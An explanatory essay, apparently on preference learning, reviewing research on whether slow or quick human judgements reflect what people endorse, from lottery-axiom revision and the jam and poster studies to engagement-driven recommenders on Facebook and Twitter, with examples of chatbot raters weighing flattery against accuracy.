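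Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online study of 500 people using only the independence axiom. This time, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, whether the rule was sensible or reversed. Those who scored below average on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the axiom, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. If revising towards the axiom were a sign of careful thought, we would expect the higher scorers to favour it more. Some people may have changed their choices out of deference to a rule they only half understood.

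### Mistake or disagreement?

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time and adjusted for some people contributing many more conflicts than others. People brought their choices into line with the sensible rule reliably more often than with its reverse for only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. They then tested the irrelevant alternatives rule on 451 new people online. Those who had accepted and broken the sensible rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. This confirms the direction of the original result, but the rate is far below the laboratory's 78%. About half of the online sample had also accepted the reversed rule, so many of them can't have been reading closely.

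Bayle and colleagues conclude that people do not see violations of the other four rules as mistakes. Two other recent studies, with larger samples, support this for independence. They confirmed Slovic and Tversky's finding that people keep violating the axiom despite arguments for it. The evidence for consistency is thin. People corrected 79% of those violations, but so few had accepted the reversed rule that only seven conflicts with it were available for comparison.

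Dominance is the strangest case because it was the most widely accepted rule, at 90% of people, yet the one they were least likely to return to after breaking it. It is hard to believe that half of those who broke it understood they were giving up better odds and wanted to. Bayle and colleagues suggest that rules about mixtures of lotteries may be too complicated for people to see where they went wrong, even when shown the conflict. The data don't distinguish people who missed the conflict from people who saw it and were content with their choices.

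Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, redesigned the experiment to give people a fairer chance to disagree with the rules. They left out the reversed rules, which may have made the sensible ones look better than they were. They also let people revise everything, whether or not they had accepted a rule or broken it. And they used lotteries in which a person might have a reason to break the rule, such as these two:

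| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30. Lottery 1 also gives a 42% chance of €9, compared with 38% for Lottery 2, so the dominance rule favours Lottery 1. But anyone who picks Lottery 1 has a one-in-five chance of getting nothing and knowing that they would have won €30 with Lottery 2. A person who hates that kind of regret could knowingly break the rule.

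The main analysis covered 237 people and four rules. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and following it, and as intentional if they ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the violations that fit either description, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. For dominance alone, the two were about equally common.

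The 70% is probably somewhat too high, because a person who had declined a rule, broken it and then clicked through the revision screens without thinking would count as an intentional violator. It also contradicts Nielsen and Rehbeck less directly than it seems to, because they offered a revision only to people who had accepted the rule. It could well be that people who hold a standard usually side with it against their own choices, and that many other people never held it. For a learner, then, a rule's popularity is weak evidence that a particular person who breaks it did so by mistake.

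### Planning for retirement twice

Benjamin and colleagues used hypothetical retirement investments instead of abstract rules. They gave 596 Cornell students what was in effect the same choice in several forms. For example, an investment might appear once as a two-stage gamble and once with the stages combined into a single set of odds. When a student's answers differed, the researchers showed both on one screen and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. Students could then keep their answers or change either or both. The researchers also showed them pairs of answers that already matched, to see how often people change their minds merely because someone asks.

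Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the whole exercise. Across both sessions, they changed their answers to agree in 46.0% of the conflicting pairs, but changed only 1.9% of the matching ones. They fixed circular preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, even more often, settling on a ranking in 72.9% of cases. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, conflicts between forms fell from 22.4% of the possible number to 8.4%, and circular preferences from 38.1% to 5.3%.

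One kind of conflict did not decline. Some students chose differently between two later investments depending on whether they had already turned down a safe one. They did so in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. They may really have cared about what they had given up, but not all in the same way, since about as many became more cautious after turning down the safe investment as became bolder.

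Students who changed an answer also gave a reason. "I made a mistake when I first chose" accounted for 45.7% of the responses, which fits the idea that revision uncovers an existing preference. But another 38.4% were "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues interpret this as people coming to understand their preferences better. Taken literally, it means that the procedure produced a new preference, and the first answer may have accurately reported the old one.

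The second session partly tests whether students were uncovering settled preferences when they revised their answers. If they were, their revised answers should agree across the two sessions more than their first answers did. Reconsidering made students much more consistent within a session, but only a little more stable from one month to the next. Agreement between sessions was 72.2% for revised answers, compared with 68.1% for first answers. Most students faced different sums of money the second time, which would lower both figures, but among those who faced the same sums, agreement still rose only from 72.5% to 77.7%.

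### Moral arguments and changed places

Time to reflect can also change moral judgements, if people have a strong argument to consider. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) used a story about an adult brother and sister who secretly have sex once, with contraception, and come to no harm. Some participants read a fairly strong argument that this was acceptable, since people evolved to feel disgust at incest because inbreeding produces unhealthy children, which was not a risk here. Others read a weak argument that it was acceptable because it added to the amount of love in the world. The quality of the argument made little difference when people had to answer straight away, but when they had to wait two minutes, those who had read the strong argument judged the siblings more leniently than those who had read the weak one.

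So time helped when people had something worth thinking about. But the experiment compared groups, and nobody gave a verdict both before and after the argument, so it can't show how many people changed their minds.

In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Karen Huang, Greene and Max Bazerman (2019) gave people a new point of view instead of an argument. They first asked people what they would want if they did not know which of those affected they would be. In the footbridge case, someone equally likely to be any of the six people has a five-in-six chance of being on the track, which gives them a selfish reason to want the push. People then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma. Across seven experiments with 6,261 participants, those who had done the exercise more often favoured the greater good, including when they chose between a more effective and a less effective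 charity for a real donation.

Besides prompting reflection, the exercise gives people a standard, impartiality, and turns moral questions into questions about odds. Someone who thinks it wrong to use a person to stop a trolley could reply that the chance of being that person is irrelevant. The experiments show that people apply impartial reasoning after someone leads them through it, but not whether they would choose it over the objection to pushing. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked that kind of question about lotteries.

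### When reflection changes little

Thinking alone does not seem to stop the order or wording of a problem from affecting judgements, even among professional philosophers. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) tested whether the order of trolley problems affected philosophers' answers. People who judge the footbridge case first tend to judge pulling the lever more harshly afterwards, and philosophers showed this effect about as strongly as other academics did. They were also just as susceptible to whether the description of a choice about a deadly disease mentioned the people who would be saved or the people who would die.

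Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This didn't reduce either effect. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these issues or had held a stable opinion beforehand. The delay was short, so the result doesn't show that a month's work on the problem would do no better, though the philosophers who claimed expertise had presumably done that work already.

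Markus Kneer and colleagues (2021) found much the same in *On Second Thought*. Some philosophers had dismissed surveys of ordinary people's intuitions, arguing that only careful reflection counts. Kneer and colleagues ran five studies with more than 1,800 people and made some of them reflect, by methods such as delaying their answers or asking them to give reasons. These people gave essentially the same verdicts as those who answered in the usual way.

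Asking for reasons has worked better on choices about risk. Benjamin and colleagues review four experiments in which people wrote down their reasons before making choices that researchers worded in different ways. The effect of the wording disappeared in one experiment and shrank in the other three. But the reviewers warn that writing down reasons makes people worse at some tasks, including certain insight puzzles, so a choice that follows written reasons isn't necessarily better.

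### What makes a judgement move

The biggest difference between the students who revised their answers and the philosophers who did not is that the students could see that their own answers conflicted. A philosopher who judged the footbridge case first has no record of what they would have said in the other order. Their answers may be consistent, and reviewing them will not show whether the order influenced them. A second answer of their own, a good argument or a change of viewpoint gives people something new to weigh against their first verdict, but telling them to think harder does not.

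People must also understand the conflict once they see it. They can quickly understand a circular preference, and they usually fix it. Conflicts about mixtures of lotteries take more work to understand, and people more often leave them unresolved.

People are also likely to keep a judgement when they have a reason for it that they still accept after examining it. Allais had such a reason, and so does anyone who picks a lottery to avoid regret. When Benjamin's students declined to make two answers match, their most common explanation (56.8%) was that the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Another 24.9% of the explanations were that some of the options were equally good. In those cases the students may have had no firm preference, and people without one can be easily persuaded to change their choice. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants said they had struggled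 most with the choices that broke the rule, and had ended up switching them all to what the rule would pick.

The rater who liked the flattering answer about the Great Wall would therefore probably not change their mind just because someone asked, "Are you sure?" They would be more likely to if they saw that pick next to another of their own, in which they had marked an answer down for building on a false premise. They might then change their pick, or they might keep both verdicts and make their criterion more precise, explaining that the second user was asking for medical advice and the first was only curious about the Moon.

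## Is the slower judgement always the one a person endorses?

When a person's quick and slow verdicts differ, a learner has to decide which to rely on. Under Kleinberg and colleagues' definition of preferences, it should rely on the slow one. That is often sensible, but a person does not always endorse their slower judgement. On the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account, a person endorses a desire when, on reflection, they want to have it. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She may well have thought about the choice for years, and she wants to be a lawyer enough to be one every day, but she does not endorse wanting it.

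People also seem to value slow thinking for its own sake. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* reports experiments in which participants rated deliberate reasoners above intuitive ones, even when both were described as having the same test score. So asking someone whether they endorse their "first reaction" or their "considered view" may partly measure how they feel about the labels.

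### Jam, courses and posters

The best-known evidence against the slower judgement comes from the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his collaborators. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' ratings of five strawberry jams with experts' ratings. After tasting the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The correlation with the experts' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, was 0.55 for the students who wrote about their major but only 0.11 for those who wrote about the jams.

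In a second study, 243 students read about nine psychology courses, and the "experts" were students who had already taken them. One group wrote reasons for and against taking each course, another rated how much every piece of information affected their interest, and a control group only read the material. Both kinds of analysis led to choices that matched expert opinion less well than the control group's did. The match was worse for the students who rated every piece of information, apparently because doing so made the courses look more alike. According to AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, a summary of the paper, the students who gave reasons did not differ significantly from the control group in how they rated the courses, but they were less likely to register for the best ones.

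But someone who likes a jam that experts dislike has not made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, acknowledged this and judged choices by people's later satisfaction. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh, and three humorous ones, including one of a cat on a rope. About half described what they liked and disliked about each poster, and the rest answered questions about their studies. Each woman then privately chose a poster to keep.

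Of the women who had not given reasons, 95% chose the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 64% of those who had. About 25 days later, the researchers phoned to ask whether the women had hung their posters, planned to keep them and still liked them. On a scale combining their answers, the women who had given reasons averaged −0.26 and the others +0.26, a gap of about half a standard deviation.

Wilson and colleagues think that people write down whatever is easiest to put into words, then adopt the attitude those words imply. The women gave about two reasons to like each humorous poster and only one to dislike it, and their ratings closely followed their reasons. Weeks later they had presumably forgotten the reasons and gone back to judging posters as they usually did.

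That explanation doesn't cover all of the results. If the trouble came from picking the wrong poster, women who gave reasons and still took a Monet or Van Gogh should have been as happy with it as control women who took the same kind of poster. But their satisfaction averaged −0.11, compared with 0.27 for the control women, after adjustment for how much they had liked the poster at first. The women chose their own posters, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and no one asked them which way of judging posters they endorsed. Still, a learner that gave more weight to choices made with written reasons would have favored the choices of the women who ended up less satisfied.

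### How well the results have held up

Neither the jam study nor the poster study seems to have had a large direct replication. Replication Index's *Replicability Audit of Timothy D. Wilson* (2018) used the strength of published results to estimate how many would be significant again if someone repeated the studies exactly. The estimate was 41% for 37 of Wilson's most-cited empirical articles, with a margin from 24% to 54%. It was 21% for results that were only just significant, which include the poster study's findings on choice and later satisfaction. These are averages over many different experiments, so they justify caution about the poster study but don't show that it is wrong.

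The jam study also has a weakness of its own, because most students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons and so had to explain tastes they were already forgetting. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, points to a footnote about students who gave their reasons straight after each jam. These students agreed more closely with the experts, but there were only five of them.

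Other researchers have had mixed results. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, describe an experiment by Halberstadt and Levine in which people who analysed their reasons got worse at predicting the winners of basketball games. In their own experiment, 153 students read 15 facts about each of four apartments. Listing reasons for four minutes made no significant difference to their ratings of the apartments.

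In *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (2009), Nordgren and Dijksterhuis had people rate Chinese characters twice, about 50 minutes apart. Ratings shifted by 7.9 points on a 50-point scale among those told to think hard, and by 5.8 among those told to use their gut. But the people thinking hard spent only 4.6 seconds on each character the first time, compared with 2.4 for the others, so the experiment is weak evidence about real reflection. Dijksterhuis has also made the bolder claim that people make complex decisions better after a few minutes of distraction than after deliberating. *On making the right choice* (2015), which combined a meta-analysis with a large replication attempt, found no reliable support for it.

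Explicit reasoning seems to help mainly when people can put the important considerations into words. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that it made people worse at an intuitive task and better at an analytic one. In Leisti and Häkkinen's *Learning to Decide with and without Reasoning* (2017), people chose between photographs that differed in easily named qualities such as blur and colour balance. Explaining their choices didn't help at the very start, but it helped them learn the task and made their preferences more stable in the long run.

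Writing down reasons should help the rater comparing two answers about the Great Wall with the false premise, which is easy to state. It may help less with tone, because a rater who finds one answer cold but can't say why might leave tone out of the explanation and then out of the verdict.

### When a fast judgement carries skill

Daniel Kahneman studied the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein studied how firefighters make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The surroundings must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, and so do nurses who can tell that a premature baby has an infection before the tests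 do. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts generally don't. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is reliable, since people can feel equally sure whether or not the conditions are met.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease he predicted.

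A learner could use these conditions to choose which quick ratings to rely on, if it had enough information about the raters. A nurse who has broken bad news to hundreds of families, and seen how they took it, may recognise the right tone immediately. Someone paid to compare chatbot answers usually never finds out whether the preferred answer helped anyone, so making ten thousand comparisons may speed up their judgements without improving them.

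It also matters whether skilled people can explain what they do. Leisti and Häkkinen describe a proposal by Dijkstra, van der Pligt and van Kleef that putting judgements into words harms people who have a practised feel for something but little vocabulary for it. It would help people who have the concepts but little practice, and make little difference to full experts and complete novices. The poster study gives this weak support at best. Giving reasons did harm mainly among women who had taken few art courses, but the difference between them and the others could have been due to chance.

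Kahneman and Klein wrote about judgements that events can prove right or wrong. In matters of taste, the nearest thing to feedback is living with the choice. People get this feedback when they own and tire of a dozen posters, or follow a chatbot's advice for a year, but raters who see an answer once do not.

### Huckleberry Finn's principle

Sometimes the quick reaction looks better than the principle. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is robbing Jim's owner. His conscience troubles him so much that he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he says white. Afterwards he blames himself for being too weak to do what he believes is right.

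In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes Huck's dilemma over whether to turn Jim in as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, in which sympathy fortunately wins. Bennett thinks people still need principles, because sympathy can be narrow or fail altogether, but that they should check those principles against their sympathies. Nomy Arpaly goes further in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). On her reading, Huck's time with Jim has taught him to see Jim as a person, and he responds to that fact rather than to a blind feeling, even though he can't state it as a reason.

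If an endorsed criterion is the standard a person would give on reflection, a learner should record Huck's as "helping a slave escape is wrong", because that is what he concludes when he reflects. Readers think his immediate reaction is better than this conclusion because they know that slavery is wrong, and a learner can't get that knowledge from Huck's behaviour. Recording him as an opponent of slavery would be inaccurate.

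Recording the lie as a slip would be just as inaccurate, because Huck repeatedly protects Jim, at some risk to himself and against his own stated principle. A learner should therefore record the principle and his pattern of protecting Jim separately, and treat the conflict as unresolved. Huck has also never tested the principle against everything he knows about Jim. If Arpaly is right about what Huck has noticed, he might well drop the principle once someone helped him test it. But that is a prediction, and the learner shouldn't record it as something Huck already believes.

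### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

Economists face a similar problem when people's choices contradict one another. Many have assumed that each person has consistent preferences distorted by errors of reasoning, attention or self-control, so removing the errors reveals what the person really wants. *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that "purifying" preferences in this way assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

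Their main example is a cafeteria where customers choose cake or fruit depending on which the manager displays more prominently. Even a customer with unlimited attention, information, reasoning power and self-control might not pick the same dessert wherever the cake was. Seeing the cake first may make a person want it more, without any false belief or mistake in reasoning. So researchers could remove every error and still find that the customer's choice depended on the display.

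The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct mistakes without believing in an inner agent. That seems right for some mistakes. If someone with a nut allergy orders a dish without knowing it contains nuts, we can discount the order without a theory of the self. But Hausman's reply doesn't guarantee that the preferences that remain after mistakes are corrected will be consistent.

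B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had already proposed a method that doesn't need such a guarantee, in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). It ranks x above y, written x P* y, only on this condition:

x P* y if the person never chooses y in any situation where x is also available.

A "situation" here includes both the options and surrounding conditions, such as the display or a time limit. If a person chooses x in some situations and y in others, the method leaves the two unranked. Researchers may first discard choices if they have independent evidence that the person took in the facts incorrectly. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step in front of cars because they look left for traffic, not because they want to be hit.

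Suppose the rater has three answers to the Moon question: the flattering one with the error, the plain correction, and a friendly correction. The rater always prefers the friendly correction to the plain one, but prefers the flattering answer to the plain one only when hurried. The method ranks the friendly correction above the plain one and leaves the plain and flattering answers unranked. If researchers can show that the hurried rater believed the Wall was visible from the Moon, they can discard the hurried picks, and the plain answer then ranks above the flattering one. But if the rater knew the truth and simply enjoyed the compliment, the hurried picks involved no factual error, and hurry alone doesn't justify discarding them.

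Infante and colleagues' objection still partly applies here, because researchers need a standard to decide what counts as a fault. If they call every choice they dislike a fault, they are again assuming the answer. The rule is also very strict when people make slips. If someone who prefers x picks y by accident 5% of the time, the chance of making 20 choices without a slip is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A learner working from real ratings would have to tolerate some exceptions and decide how many.

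### Different routes to a settled view

A judgement that a person reaches after long reflection, and keeps, may still depend on how they reached it. Brown suggests that the lawyer's frustration might have begun only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself as a lawyer. On this view, the conversation helped to create her wish to be a painter. Had the colleague asked what she liked about her best cases, she might have ended up equally content to stay in law. Brown adds that people still need to understand themselves to form desires that suit them. This would rule out some of the possible outcomes but could leave more than one.

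The clearest evidence of this kind is a 2012 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, which found that the order in which philosophers judged moral cases influenced both their verdicts and which general principles they endorsed afterwards. The study doesn't show how long the difference lasted, and some might have changed their minds after another week's thought.

One reason for such effects is that people use their past choices as evidence of what they want. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes an experiment in which people picked a favourite jam and the experimenters secretly swapped it for another. Participants then justified a choice they had never made. If people infer their preferences from earlier judgements, the first judgement can shape later ones.

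Suppose a rater first considers a user with a dangerous mistake about medicine, and concludes that a chatbot should always put accuracy first. The rater then considers a widower who says his wife is watching over him, and decides that the chatbot should let the remark pass, but as a rare exception. If the same rater had started with the widower, they might have concluded that kindness comes first and treated the medical case as the exception. Either way, the rater gives the same two verdicts and has a rule that fits them. The two rules lead to different verdicts only on a new prompt, such as one from a proud beginner who asks for an opinion on a bad novel.

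People can also reach different judgements because they have different information, but sharing the missing facts may lead them to agree. A learner could test for this by giving people the same facts and arguments in different orders and checking whether their views eventually converge. If they do, the early differences were only steps toward the same view, but if they don't, more thinking time won't by itself reveal which view is the person's own.

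A learner can then report a range. Suppose one route leads the rater to give accuracy 60% of the weight and warmth 40%, and another leads to 80% and 20%. Compare a plain answer with a flattering one that is one point less accurate but two points warmer. Relative to the flattering answer, the plain one scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on the first set of weights and 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4 on the second. A learner that averaged the weights would get 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1 and report a slight preference for the plain answer, which would hide that the two routes favour different answers.

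If the flattering answer is only one point warmer, the plain answer wins by 0.2 with the first weights and by 0.6 with the second, so the chatbot can give the plain answer without settling which weights are right. In the earlier comparison, it would do better to ask the user or look for a friendlier way to be accurate. However, the range covers only the routes that someone has tried, and another argument or another order could widen it.

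## What has happened when systems learned from quick reactions?

Recommender systems and chatbots have learned from clicks, viewing time and thumbs-up ratings for years. Where researchers have compared the results with what users say they want, the two often differ. Hurried judgement is one possible reason, and slower ratings would help only if it is the cause. But a company may also profit from clicks that its users regret, or the system may lack information that clicks don't provide, such as how much someone liked what they clicked on.

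### Films recommended by strangers

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested the effect of speed most directly. They studied people's tendency to favour their own group. Earlier psychologists had found that snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow ones, so an algorithm that learns from snap decisions should be more prejudiced too. Agan and colleagues write the chance that a person clicks on an item as:

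P(click) = e^(u(1 − b·g)) / (1 + e^(u(1 − b·g)))

Here u is how much the person values the item, g is 1 if the item comes from someone outside the person's group and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the size of the bias. They assume that b is larger when people choose fast. Take items with u = 1. The person clicks on 73% of those from their own group. They click on 69% of those from the other group if b is 0.2, and on 62% if b is 0.5. They value all the items equally, but a system that ranks by clicks will put the other group's items lower, and lower still if it learned from fast choices. (The formula makes sense only for items that people like. When u is negative, a larger b makes a click on the other group's items more likely, which is the reverse of prejudice.)

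For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 981 people online, roughly matching the US population by race. Each person browsed film reviews, three at a time, under headings such as "Amanda A. recommends", and picked four films, knowing they would get a link to watch one of them. The researchers chose names that signaled race and gender and assigned them at random, so the films could not explain a preference for some names over others. People in the rushed condition had five minutes, were told this was not much time, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had fifteen minutes, were told this was plenty, and saw a clock that counted in minutes. Five minutes is much longer than the four-second deadlines in some two-response experiments, though one participant complained that the timer ran too fast to read any of the recommendations.

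The second experiment used 753 white men, which made it simpler to define who belonged to each participant's own group. After each experiment, Agan and colleagues trained one recommender on the choices of 70% of the rushed participants and another on those of 70% of the unhurried participants. Both recommenders then ranked films for the remaining participants.

| | Extra chance of choosing a film recommended by one's own group | How much higher the recommender ranked such films |
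|---|---|---|
| First experiment, unhurried | 1.4 percentage points | about 1 place |
| First experiment, rushed | 3.1 points | 2.7 places |
| Second experiment, unhurried | 0.8 points | 1.9 places |
| Second experiment, rushed | 0.5 points | 3.3 places |

The first experiment fits the theory. In the second, neither figure for people's choices was statistically significant, and the rushed men showed slightly less favouritism than the unhurried ones. All four gaps in the rankings were significant.

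A ranking can magnify a small difference. If a recommender predicts that people will click on 18.5% of own-group films and 18% of otherwise identical films from the other group, it will list every own-group film first. That could explain why the recommenders in the second experiment were biased even though the men's choices hardly seemed to be. But it doesn't explain why the recommender trained on rushed choices was more biased than the other. A recommender trained on a few hundred people can pick up chance patterns, and this one may have done so.

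Agan and colleagues also ran a third experiment, in which some people chose from a list ranked by a recommender trained on rushed choices, and others chose from a randomly ordered list. Those with the ranked list favoured their own group more. The researchers call this a "double penalty", because people see fewer of the other group's recommendations near the top and then choose fewer of the ones they see.

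Speed is the best explanation for the first experiment's result, since the researchers assigned it at random, but one positive result and one null result don't settle the matter. Two larger experiments would help, and Agan (2025) registered a plan for them under the same title, *Automating Automaticity*. Each would have 1,600 white men, half of them rushed. The limit would be five minutes in one experiment and one minute in the other, because the researchers don't know how fast people must go before they feel stressed or start choosing automatically. The registry entry gives no results. According to the plan, an experiment of that size can detect a difference of 2.1 percentage points between rushed and unhurried favouritism. The difference in the first experiment was 1.7 points, so the larger experiments might still miss it.

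### Two rankings on Facebook

The same researchers looked for the pattern on Facebook by comparing two algorithms. News Feed ranks posts from a user's friends, and People You May Know ranks people the user might want to add. In a survey, 300 users said they deliberated more about adding a friend than about interacting with a post, by 0.22 standard deviations on an index of nine measures. News Feed therefore probably learns from more automatic behaviour than People You May Know does.

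For the audit, 662 US users shared their screens on a video call and rated each personal post among the first 60 items in their feed on a seven-point scale from "can skip" to "definitely want to see". An interviewer noted each poster's apparent race. Then 436 of the users went through their first 60 friend suggestions. Among posts that users rated equally, News Feed ranked those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. Agan and colleagues found no such gap in the friend suggestions, and their data rule out one larger than about 0.19 places.

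They repeated the audit with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. News Feed ranked posts from the user's own religion 1.11 places higher. The gap in friend suggestions was only about a fifth of a place, but with so few users it could have been as large as 0.84 places.

The users' own ratings showed almost no favouritism. They might have hidden it, but the researchers never told them the study was about race, and none of the 50 US users asked to guess its purpose mentioned race. Among 104 US users who also showed their recent activity, people of their own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts they most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in their feed, and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. The feed's percentage was between the other two, as one would expect of an algorithm that learns mostly from behaviour.

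Agan and colleagues caution that the audits don't isolate automaticity, because the two algorithms differ in other ways and outsiders can't see how either works. The researchers also asked users whether they wanted to see a post, but only how familiar a suggested friend was, and users may not want to connect with everyone they know. Another possible cause is that users have closer friends within their own group and react to those friends' posts out of loyalty, without much wanting to see them. The gap persisted when the researchers excluded family members, which partly addresses this concern. Speed is a reasonable explanation for the Facebook results, but differences between the two products could also explain them.

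### When longer sessions mean less benefit

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that aims only to make its users better off but can observe only how long they stay. They deliberately leave out the motive to earn money from attention, which could otherwise be blamed for results like those above. Their model is a small formal case of the inversion problem, the difficulty of inferring what a person wants from their behaviour.

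In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user goes through a stream of items such as videos. "System 2" stands for the user's long-run, thoughtful self, and "System 1" stands for impulse. After each item, System 2 is still interested with probability q. While it is, each item is worth v on average, compared with W for whatever else the user could be doing. Each item also has a probability p of triggering System 1, which makes the user go straight on to the next item even if System 2 has lost interest. They call p the content's "moreishness", after the quality in snacks that makes people want to keep eating.

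A session then has two parts. Until System 2 loses interest, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, System 1 keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These are worth nothing to System 2, and each costs W in lost time. Adding the two parts gives:

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

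System 2 knows roughly what a visit will be worth, so the user stays away altogether if the expected benefit is negative.

Suppose q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1. System 2 then wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each. Here is what happens if the platform makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else:

| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Session length | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
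| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9, if the user came | 0 | 0, because the user stays away |

Sessions get longer as the benefit shrinks, and they are longest at the point where the user gains nothing. Slightly past that point, the user quits. Someone who tracked only session length would think the user had grown steadily more enthusiastic and then left without warning.

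The platform could instead have made its videos interesting for longer. Raising q from 0.9 to about 0.93, with p at 0, also gives an average session of 14 items, but the user's benefit is then 7 instead of 1. The platform can't tell from average session length which of these changes it has made. Moreish content isn't always bad, either. If more moreish videos are also more enjoyable, length and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge.

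Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content with the longest sessions can fail to be the most beneficial for only two reasons. Either it is more moreish, or it holds System 2's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second can happen without any impulse, as when someone watches a long series of instructional videos because nobody offered them a short one that would have been enough.

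*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) describes another failure that doesn't involve impulse, since its users always pick the option worth most to them. Everyone quite likes the popular items, while a small minority loves the niche ones and everybody else dislikes them. The platform shows two items at a time and tries to maximise how often users pick something. If the minority is small enough, the platform's best policy is never to show a niche item, so it never learns who would have loved one. A policy that starts with one item of each type and then adapts to each user's picks is far better for users. In one calculation, for a platform that puts a lot of weight on the future, this policy reduced engagement by 0.12% and raised users' benefit by 53.4%.

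In that second model, the only problem is missing information. In the first, impulse harms users, and the platform doesn't correct for it because it can't observe p or q. The models show that a platform can fail its users without bad motives. They don't show how much real scrolling is impulsive, since Kleinberg and colleagues didn't estimate p from anyone's behaviour. The models are also based on the assumption that System 2's preferences are the person's actual ones.

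### Asking Twitter users what they want to see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 audit of the ranking algorithm of Twitter, now called X. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the tweets together and asked the user about each one, including whether the user wanted to be shown tweets like it.

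Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm chooses their tweets than when tweets appear in chronological order. But users in the audit said they wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted its political tweets less (0.18). The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and users felt worse about that side after reading them (0.17).

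Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by how much the user had said they wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. This selection was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But almost all the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

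On Facebook, users' ratings favoured their own race or religion less than the feed did, while on Twitter, users' ratings favoured their own political side more than the feed did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side partly on purpose. If so, a slower rating won't remove that preference. The pool of tweets users could choose from was also very small, and it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents.

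These ratings may not have been carefully thought through either. Each user answered a series of questions about roughly twenty tweets, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have got tired.

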